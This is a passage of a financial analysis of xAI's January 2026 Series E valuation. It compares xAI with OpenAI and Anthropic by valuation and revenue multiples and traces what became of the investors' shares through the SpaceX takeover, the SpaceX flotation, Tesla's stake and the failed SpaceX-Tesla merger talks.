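| xAI | November 2025 to January 2026 | $230 billion | About $250 billion |

xAI therefore ranked third, behind OpenAI and Anthropic. It would rank second if Anthropic were valued at $183 billion, the price in its last completed round in September, because Anthropic had not closed its new round by 6 January. But xAI had not collected all of its money by that date either, and nobody could have bought new Anthropic shares in January at September's price. In June 2026, Fortune still described Anthropic as a $183 billion company in December 2025.

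### Reasons to distrust the ranking

Anthropic's valuation was about 1.5 times xAI's, whether or not both figures include the newly raised money. Including it for only one company would change the gap a little, but Anthropic's valuation would still be higher.

OpenAI's valuation is harder to compare because it came from a resale of staff shares, which raised no new money for the company. Ghaffary notes that the value in such a sale is separate from the valuation a company gets in a funding round. Staff usually hold stock without the protection that new investors receive, so new preferred shares in OpenAI might well have sold for more. But the resale tested demand for only 1.3% of the company, while xAI sold nearly 8% of itself in the Series E. OpenAI had allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion of stock, but they sold less than that. Ghaffary's source took the shortfall as a possible sign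 that staff were confident in the company, but buyers' reluctance to pay that much could also explain it.

Leaving out resales would oddly put Anthropic first, at $350 billion, because OpenAI's last funding round before January, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, had valued it at $300 billion.

Old figures cause larger errors. Sacra's *xAI*, a profile of the company, gives xAI's valuation as $250 billion but on the same page lists older valuations of $157 billion for OpenAI and $60 billion for Anthropic. A hurried reader would wrongly conclude that xAI was the most valuable of the three. Even a three-month gap matters when valuations are rising this fast. The Decoder reported in January that OpenAI was planning to raise money at a valuation of $750 billion, 50% higher than in October.

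xAI's valuation included the social network X, and neither rival owned a social network. Subtracting X at its merger price of $33 billion leaves $197 billion for the rest of xAI. If X had instead gained value at the same rate as the whole group since the merger, it would be worth about $67 billion, leaving $163 billion. Without X, xAI would still have ranked third, and it might not have been clearly ahead of Anthropic even at Anthropic's September valuation.

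### Valuation divided by revenue

Investors often compare companies by their multiple, which is the valuation divided by a year's revenue. A $350 billion company can have a lower multiple than a $230 billion one if its revenue is much higher. A high multiple usually means that investors expect sales to grow quickly.

The table uses pre-money valuations. It gives one multiple based on 2025 revenue and another based on the pace of sales around the turn of the year.

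| Company | Valuation | 2025 revenue | Multiple | Recent annual pace | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $500 billion | $13 billion (forecast) | 38 | $17.4 billion | 29 |
| Anthropic | $350 billion | $4.6 billion | 76 | Over $9 billion | Under 39 |
| xAI, including X | $230 billion | $3.2 billion | 72 | $3.3 billion | 70 |

The revenue figures come from sources of very different quality:

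- **xAI.** The 2025 figure is the AI segment's revenue in SpaceX's audited accounts, including advertising on X. The recent pace is the segment's revenue for January to March 2026, multiplied by four.
- **Anthropic.** Reuters found the figure of nearly $4.6 billion in a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The recent pace is Anthropic's run rate, another name for annualized revenue, which had passed $9 billion by January according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.
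- **OpenAI.** The $13 billion is the company's own projection, reported by Parameter. RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale* put revenue in the first half of 2025 at about $4.3 billion. OpenAI therefore needed $8.7 billion in the second half to meet its projection, and the table doubles that to get an annual pace.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count some sales differently. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic's revenue is $100 gross or $80 net. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic is understood to record some of these sales gross, while OpenAI records certain cloud sales net. The effect is probably modest. If half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud companies that kept a fifth of it, counting those sales net would raise its multiple for 2025 from 76 to about 85.

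Anthropic's valuation was a slightly higher multiple of 2025 revenue than xAI's. But Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, while revenue in xAI's segment had grown by 22%. Calculating the multiples from the recent pace of sales instead therefore cuts Anthropic's roughly in half and barely changes xAI's.

Anthropic's valuation had also kept roughly in step with its sales. In August 2025 its run rate was just over $5 billion, so its September pre-money valuation of $170 billion was at most 34 times revenue. By January both the run rate and the valuation had roughly doubled, and the multiple was at most 39. xAI's valuation also doubled, from $113 billion at the merger to $230 billion, but its revenue grew far less. Its investors must have become far more optimistic about its future sales.

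Anthropic's next results made its January valuation of $350 billion look cheap. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter. These figures imply that Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, slightly more than in all of 2025. At that pace, the January valuation was only about 18 times annual revenue. Investors in January could not have known this, but they were at least extrapolating from growth that had already begun.

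### The multiple without X

Including X makes xAI look cheaper relative to its sales. Sacra estimates that xAI without X was bringing in about $500 million a year. This is close to a figure from internal documents seen by Bloomberg, which, according to Sacra, showed revenue of $107 million in the third quarter, nearly double the quarter before. Sacra says the $107 million covers the merged company, but this must be a mistake, because the merged company was bringing in roughly $800 million a quarter.

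Dividing the full $230 billion by $500 million gives a multiple of 460, which overstates the price of the AI business because the $230 billion also covered X. Excluding X from both numbers gives a multiple of between 330 and 390, depending on how much X was worth. Anthropic's multiple on a similar basis was under 39, so investors were paying at least eight times as much for a dollar of xAI's AI revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's.

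Including X's revenue can also distort growth rates. Sacra's profile lists xAI's revenue growth in 2025 as 3,730%, based on an increase from about $100 million in 2024, before the merger, to $3.8 billion a year later, after xAI had acquired X and its advertising revenue. Revenue from AI products grew several times over, but far less than 38 times.

### Was xAI worth a higher multiple?

xAI's own argument was about computing. The New York Times quotes its January statement that the money would help "expand its decisive compute advantage". Sacra makes a similar case for xAI, and adds that the company can train its models on live data from X and draw on Musk's other businesses.

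xAI had indeed built data centres unusually quickly, and it was right that computing would be scarce. Dina reports that Anthropic's agreements with xAI could bring it up to $84.5 billion of computing capacity through 2029, well above the roughly $45 billion in the contract of May 2026. "Decisive" is another matter. Anthropic didn't need to build its own Colossus to compete, because it could rent one. It had also committed $111.1 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Owning scarce chips is profitable, but a company that mainly rents them out would not normally sell for 70 times revenue.

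The argument from X's data is weaker than Sacra suggests. Sacra calls xAI's access exclusive, but X also sells data licences to other companies, though the licences may forbid them from training models on it. Sacra also lists the reliance on X as a risk, calling it a "single point of failure" and noting that European privacy concerns had already led to some concessions. X's distribution let xAI put Grok in front of several hundred million people at almost no cost, but only about one in six of them used it in December 2025.

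Musk had reportedly told xAI's staff that his ability to raise money was an advantage over competitors. Loyal investors are valuable to a company spending over a billion dollars a month more than it earns, because they make it less likely to run out of money before its product succeeds. But this hardly set xAI apart, since Anthropic raised $30 billion a few weeks later and OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

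One argument against a high multiple is that few users paid, as theinnovationattorney pointed out in its comparison with Spotify. Another, from Sacra, is that xAI spent far more than it earned. It used $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025 and had revenue of $107 million in the third quarter. These figures cover different periods, so comparing them directly overstates the gap. But even if AI revenue in each of the first two quarters was half the third quarter's, xAI spent more than thirty times what its AI products brought in.

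The critics have the more convincing argument about Grok. The best reason to value xAI at $230 billion was its data centres, which made it a different bet from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The comparison in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since been valued at more than $1 trillion. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's valuation overtook OpenAI's for the first time in May 2026, when Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

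OpenAI's latest round has gone less smoothly. Deutscher, citing Bloomberg, reported that investors had wired $11 billion on 6 November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that up to $9 billion more could follow. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, suggests that the $1.25 trillion is pre-money. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still having trouble reaching it. The shortfall is a sign that other investors thought the valuation too high.

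OpenAI's sales have stopped growing. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and roughly 20% below what the company had hoped for. This figure is partly a forecast, because OpenAI adds its income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products.

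Anthropic went public on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) reported that public investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and that seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, bought another 313 million at the same price. The two sales totaled $119.5 billion, a small part of which went to existing shareholders. Nvidia had now invested in both Anthropic and xAI while selling chips to the industry, but public investors paid more than three quarters of the total in Anthropic's sales.

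Anthropic's share price fell to $73.85 in the second week of trading, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported that it reached a record $123.18 on 3 December.

Anthropic's market value is harder to establish than its share price because sources count the shares differently. Landymore puts the company's valuation in the flotation at $1.5 trillion, which implies 18.1 billion shares at $83. *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial newspaper 每日经济新闻, gives $1.57 trillion on 3 December at $118.86 a share, which implies only 13.2 billion. The smaller count probably leaves out staff options and securities that had not yet become ordinary shares. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo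 and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gives $1.6 trillion on 21 November. Comparing that with the newspaper's figure would suggest that Anthropic had lost value, even though its shares were climbing to a record.

xAI's $230 billion was a fully diluted figure, so the larger count makes for a fairer comparison. It gives Anthropic a value of about $2.1 trillion on 3 December. The rise from the November low to the close on 30 November alone added between $430 billion and $590 billion, depending on the count. Even the lower figure is nearly twice what investors thought xAI was worth in January.

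At $2.1 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue (the quarter's revenue multiplied by four). OpenAI's multiple is 25 using its own annualized revenue figure. But 虎嗅网 reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion. Multiplying that by four, as for Anthropic, gives OpenAI a multiple of about 32 as well.

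xAI no longer has a separate valuation to compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, because investors can now buy into it only through SpaceX, which also has rocket and satellite businesses. Nolan reports that SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June, but that figure covered the whole company.

Applying the rivals' multiple would not reliably value the AI segment, because about half of the segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was rent from Anthropic, which can cancel at short notice. Revenue that quarter was $7.56 billion, and 32 times the annual equivalent is nearly $970 billion.

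## The SpaceX takeover and flotation as tests of the price

Series E investors held xAI shares for only a few weeks before SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026 and replaced their shares with SpaceX shares. SpaceX went public on 12 June at $135 a share, and its shares have had a market price since. Both events put a new price on what the Series E investors had bought, but outsiders helped set the price only in June.

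### A takeover at the Series E price

Musk announced the takeover in a signed statement on SpaceX's website. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) attributes the valuations of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI to people familiar with the matter, and reports that a memo to staff gave the combined figure. GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*, a Reuters story, attributes the same valuations to a single source.

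SpaceX's prospectus supports the split that valued xAI at $250 billion of the combined company's $1.25 trillion. Musk's pay award at xAI had steps $100 billion apart, each worth 1% of the company. After the takeover, SpaceX set the steps $500 billion apart and made each worth 0.20% of the combined company. These fivefold changes make sense if xAI was a fifth of the total.

Each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 SpaceX shares. Domain-b's *SpaceX Acquires xAI in Record-Setting $1.25 Trillion Deal* puts the price of a SpaceX share in the deal at roughly $527, which made each xAI share worth about $75.46. Eligible staff could take exactly $75.46 a share in cash instead. Investors had just paid the same price in the Series E, so the takeover reused that price and did not test it.

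Because SpaceX paid almost entirely in shares, only the ratio between the two companies' values mattered, as in the 2025 merger with X. SpaceX's previous sale of existing shares had valued it at roughly $800 billion, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. At that valuation, each $75.46 xAI share would have been worth a higher 0.179 SpaceX shares, and xAI's owners would have received about 24% of the combined company. Musk instead raised SpaceX's value by a quarter and kept xAI's at the Series E level, which benefited SpaceX's other shareholders. A Series E investor who still valued SpaceX at $800 billion would have thought the SpaceX stock received for each xAI share was worth only about $60.

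The ratio was the same for common and preferred stock, so Series E investors gave up their right to be repaid first. They received ordinary SpaceX shares, which ranked behind SpaceX's preferred stock until the flotation. This cost them little, since SpaceX's preferred holders had a prior claim to about $6.5 billion of a company supposedly worth $1.25 trillion.

SpaceX's accounts provide no check on the $250 billion either. Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX kept xAI's assets at their historical values, as happened in the merger with X. SpaceX never recorded the $250 billion, so it won't have to write that amount down if xAI does badly. At the end of March the whole group, including its rockets and satellites, had total assets of $102 billion.

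### What happened to Tesla's $2 billion

Tesla's investment is the easiest to follow because the amount it paid and the number of shares it received are both public. Its $2 billion investment in the Series E became 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, or $105.32 per share after the five-for-one split.

| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price | Value of Tesla's stake | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, February | $105.32 | $2.00 billion | None |
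| Flotation, June | $135.00 | $2.56 billion | 28% |
| Late October | $145.23 | $2.76 billion | 38% |
| 27 November | $127.44 | $2.42 billion | 21% |
| 4 December | About $132 | $2.51 billion | 25% |

The autumn prices are from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026) reports that the shares were up 1.51% at $134 before trading began on Monday 7 December, so the December price, the previous Friday's close, must have been about $132, slightly below the offer price.

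Any other Series E investor who kept the SpaceX shares has the same 25% gain. At a SpaceX share price of $132, the stock received for one Series E share is worth about $94.60. Staff who took $75.46 a share in cash did not get that increase.

Tesla recorded an unrealized profit of about $1 billion on its SpaceX shares for the second quarter, even though it valued them at a discount that *Tesla's Investment in SpaceX* (Usvyatsky, 2026) calls unusual. About half of that profit had gone by early December.

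### Why the gain does not show what xAI was worth

The flotation is a much better test of the price than the takeover. SpaceX offered 555.6 million shares at $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, and its banks could buy enough extra shares to bring that to $86 billion. Most of the buyers had no connection with Musk, and anyone who thought the price too high could refuse. The buyers took about 5% of the company, and investors have been trading its shares ever since.

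A SpaceX share combined rockets, the Starlink satellite internet service and AI. At the valuations used in the takeover, the rockets and satellites made up four fifths of the share's value. Tesla's $2 billion investment in xAI therefore became about $400 million in AI and $1.6 billion in SpaceX's older businesses. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026) describes the takeover as having "rerouted Tesla's AI stake".

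At $135 a share, the combined company was worth about $1.6 trillion, excluding the money raised in the flotation. Musk had valued it at $1.25 trillion. The $1.6 trillion total is consistent with many different values for xAI.

| Rockets and satellites | xAI | Change in xAI's value since the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 trillion | $600 billion | Up 140% |
| $1.28 trillion | $320 billion | Up 28% |
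| $1.35 trillion | $250 billion | None |
| $1.50 trillion | $100 billion | Down 60% |

Tesla would have gained 28% in every one of these cases, including the one in which xAI lost more than half its value.

Even a separate price for xAI at the June flotation would not have shown what it was worth in January, because conditions had changed. SpaceX signed its contract to rent chips to Anthropic in May, after the takeover and a month before the flotation. Investors had also become keener on AI companies generally. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose from $380 billion early in the year to $965 billion in May.

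The share price still makes it less likely that xAI was nearly worthless, though it hardly helps to distinguish a value of $230 billion from one of $150 billion. If investors had thought in June that xAI was worthless and the rest of SpaceX was worth $1 trillion, they would have paid about $84 a share. They paid $135 after seeing the AI segment's losses in the prospectus.

### Estimating the AI segment's value

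SpaceX publishes the AI segment's revenue and losses but not its assets or debts, so outsiders can only estimate the segment's value by dividing up the value of the whole company. *SpaceX-Tesla merger talks collapse as valuation gap sinks megadeal* (Almazora, 2026) gives SpaceX's market value as $1.79 trillion at its last close before 7 December. The table applies some simple methods to that figure.

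| Method | Implied value of the AI segment |
|---|---|
| Share of group revenue, January to March 2026 (17%) | $310 billion |
| Share agreed in the takeover (20%) | $360 billion |
| Subtract $1 trillion for the rest, as in the takeover | $790 billion |
| Share of group revenue, July to September 2026 (52%) | $930 billion |
| Subtract $800 billion for the rest, as in the earlier share sale | $990 billion |

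The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest, and some of the methods are poor. Subtracting a fixed amount assumes that the rockets and satellites have not gained value since the winter. But the satellite business made an operating profit of $2.37 billion in the third quarter, twice as much as in the first, so the two estimates that use this method are probably too high.

Dividing SpaceX's value among its segments by revenue treats a dollar of rent from Anthropic, which can cancel with 90 days' notice, the same as a dollar from a Starlink subscriber. The AI segment's share of revenue tripled between the first and third quarters, yet SpaceX's shares now cost slightly less than they did in June. Investors may have expected the rent when they bought, since the contract was in the prospectus, or they may doubt that it will last.

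Valuing the segments by profit instead would make the AI segment look much less valuable. The AI and rocket businesses together made about $420 million of SpaceX's $2.79 billion operating profit in the third quarter. An investor who valued the satellite business at 150 times its annualized profit would put it at $1.42 trillion, leaving $370 billion for AI and rockets combined. A multiple of 100 would leave $840 billion. The remainder depends mostly on the value of the satellite business, which is unrelated to Grok.

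All of these estimates are above $250 billion, but the AI segment has changed since the Series E investors bought their shares. It spent up to $43 billion on equipment in the first nine months of 2026, and SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Subtracting both amounts from the $360 billion leaves about $257 billion, close to the takeover price. This does not independently support that price, because the $360 billion came from the takeover's own split.

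SpaceX's $1.77 trillion valuation at the flotation included 1.3 billion restricted shares that Musk will keep only if he meets targets such as establishing a city of a million people on Mars. At $135 each, those shares made up $176 billion of the total. Leaving them out would lower the table's percentage-based estimates by roughly a tenth and the two based on subtraction by about a fifth.

### Objections to the deals among Musk's companies

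Some shareholders of Tesla and SpaceX had a more basic question than price: why were their companies investing in xAI at all?

In July 2025, before the takeover, the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX had invested $2 billion in xAI. According to Fortune (2025), SpaceX had little business reason to invest, because it used Grok only for some of Starlink's customer support. Musk tacitly confirmed the investment. He also wrote that Tesla "would have invested in xAI long ago" if it had been up to him, and promised Tesla's shareholders a vote.

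Accounts of that vote conflict. Teslarati wrote that shareholders had approved potential stakes in xAI, while The Deep Dive reported in the headline of *Tesla Doubles Down On xAI With $2B Investment* that they had said no. Both could be right in a sense if more shareholders voted for the proposal than against it but abstentions kept it from passing. In any case, Tesla did not have clear shareholder approval.

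Tesla announced its $2 billion investment in xAI in January 2026, writing that it had invested on "market terms consistent with those previously agreed to by other investors". Some Tesla shareholders were already suing Musk for diverting AI resources from Tesla to xAI. Electrek (2026) called the investment's logic circular, since Tesla was now paying the company that had allegedly benefited at its expense.

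The share records support Tesla's account of the price, because they show that it paid the same $75.46 a share as everyone else. But as Electrek pointed out, a fair price doesn't settle whether Tesla should have been investing in Musk's private companies during that lawsuit.

On Tesla's earnings call, executives argued that working with xAI would let Tesla spend less on AI itself. Musk said the investment would eventually help Tesla manage large fleets of self-driving cars and robots. "We're just doing what shareholders asked us to do, pretty much," he added, according to Fortune (2026). Several investors had argued for a stake in xAI. However, Tesla could have bought xAI's services without buying its shares.

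Tesla also had a commercial interest in xAI that got less attention. From 2024 to April 2026, xAI bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla, mainly its large Megapack batteries. Like Nvidia, Tesla was investing in a good customer. That gives its investment a clearer business purpose, but it makes the $75.46 a share that Tesla paid weaker evidence of what the shares were worth.

Investors had made similar complaints about Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase in 2016 of SolarCity, a solar power company in which Musk was the largest shareholder. They challenged the deal as a bailout, but Musk eventually won in Delaware's supreme court (Fortune, 2025). The case shows that a deal between Musk's companies can survive a lawsuit, but it is not evidence about the price of this one.

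Musk's pay had also depended on xAI's valuation. For reaching the first step of his xAI award, he received 25.2 million SpaceX shares, worth about $2.7 billion at the takeover price. In March SpaceX cancelled the whole award, including those shares, and replaced it with 302 million restricted shares, which he can keep only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds very large data centres in space. The new award could be worth far more, but he is much less likely to receive it.

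SpaceX's main response to concerns about such dealings was a policy it planned to adopt when it went public. Its audit committee would review transactions with directors, executives and large shareholders, and a committee member with an interest in a deal could not take part in the decision. The policy would have been useful a year earlier, because by June SpaceX had already bought xAI, issued Tesla its shares and guaranteed three equipment leases with Valor, the investment firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias.

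The policy also pre-approves some kinds of transaction. Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes after the flotation, which would let SpaceX opt out of some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. SpaceX expected Gracias to join the committee that oversees executive pay and board nominations.

### The failed merger with Tesla

In October 2026 Musk told investors that SpaceX and Tesla were discussing a merger. 金融界's *美股异动* (2026) reported that he thought it was a good idea but said he would stay out of the negotiations because of his conflict of interest. Each company appointed a special committee to negotiate. On 7 December they announced that the talks had ended because they could not agree on terms, including valuation.

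This time Musk controlled only one side of the deal. He has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX but owns only about a fifth of Tesla. Almazora reported that Gil Luria, the D.A. Davidson analyst who had also commented on the price of X in 2025, said this was why Tesla's committee was able to turn the deal down. Nobody on xAI's side could have done the same in February, because Musk had a majority of the votes there too.

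The failure doesn't show that SpaceX's shares are overpriced. Analysts at Yorkville Ives thought Tesla's side needed more than $475 a share. EconoTimes' *SpaceX, Tesla Shares Rise on Report of Possible Year-End Agreement* (2026) reports that Tesla closed at $413.73 on 30 November, so $475 would have been a premium of about 15%. Bob Lang of the investment firm Explosive Options blamed Tesla's shareholders for asking too much. But in a share swap, asking for more SpaceX shares per Tesla share has the same effect as lowering SpaceX's price, so we can't tell from the dispute which company's price was wrong.

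A merger would also have given Series E investors a stake in a car company and made xAI an even smaller part of what they own. They still hold shares in a rocket, satellite and AI company. SpaceX's share price barely moved on the news.
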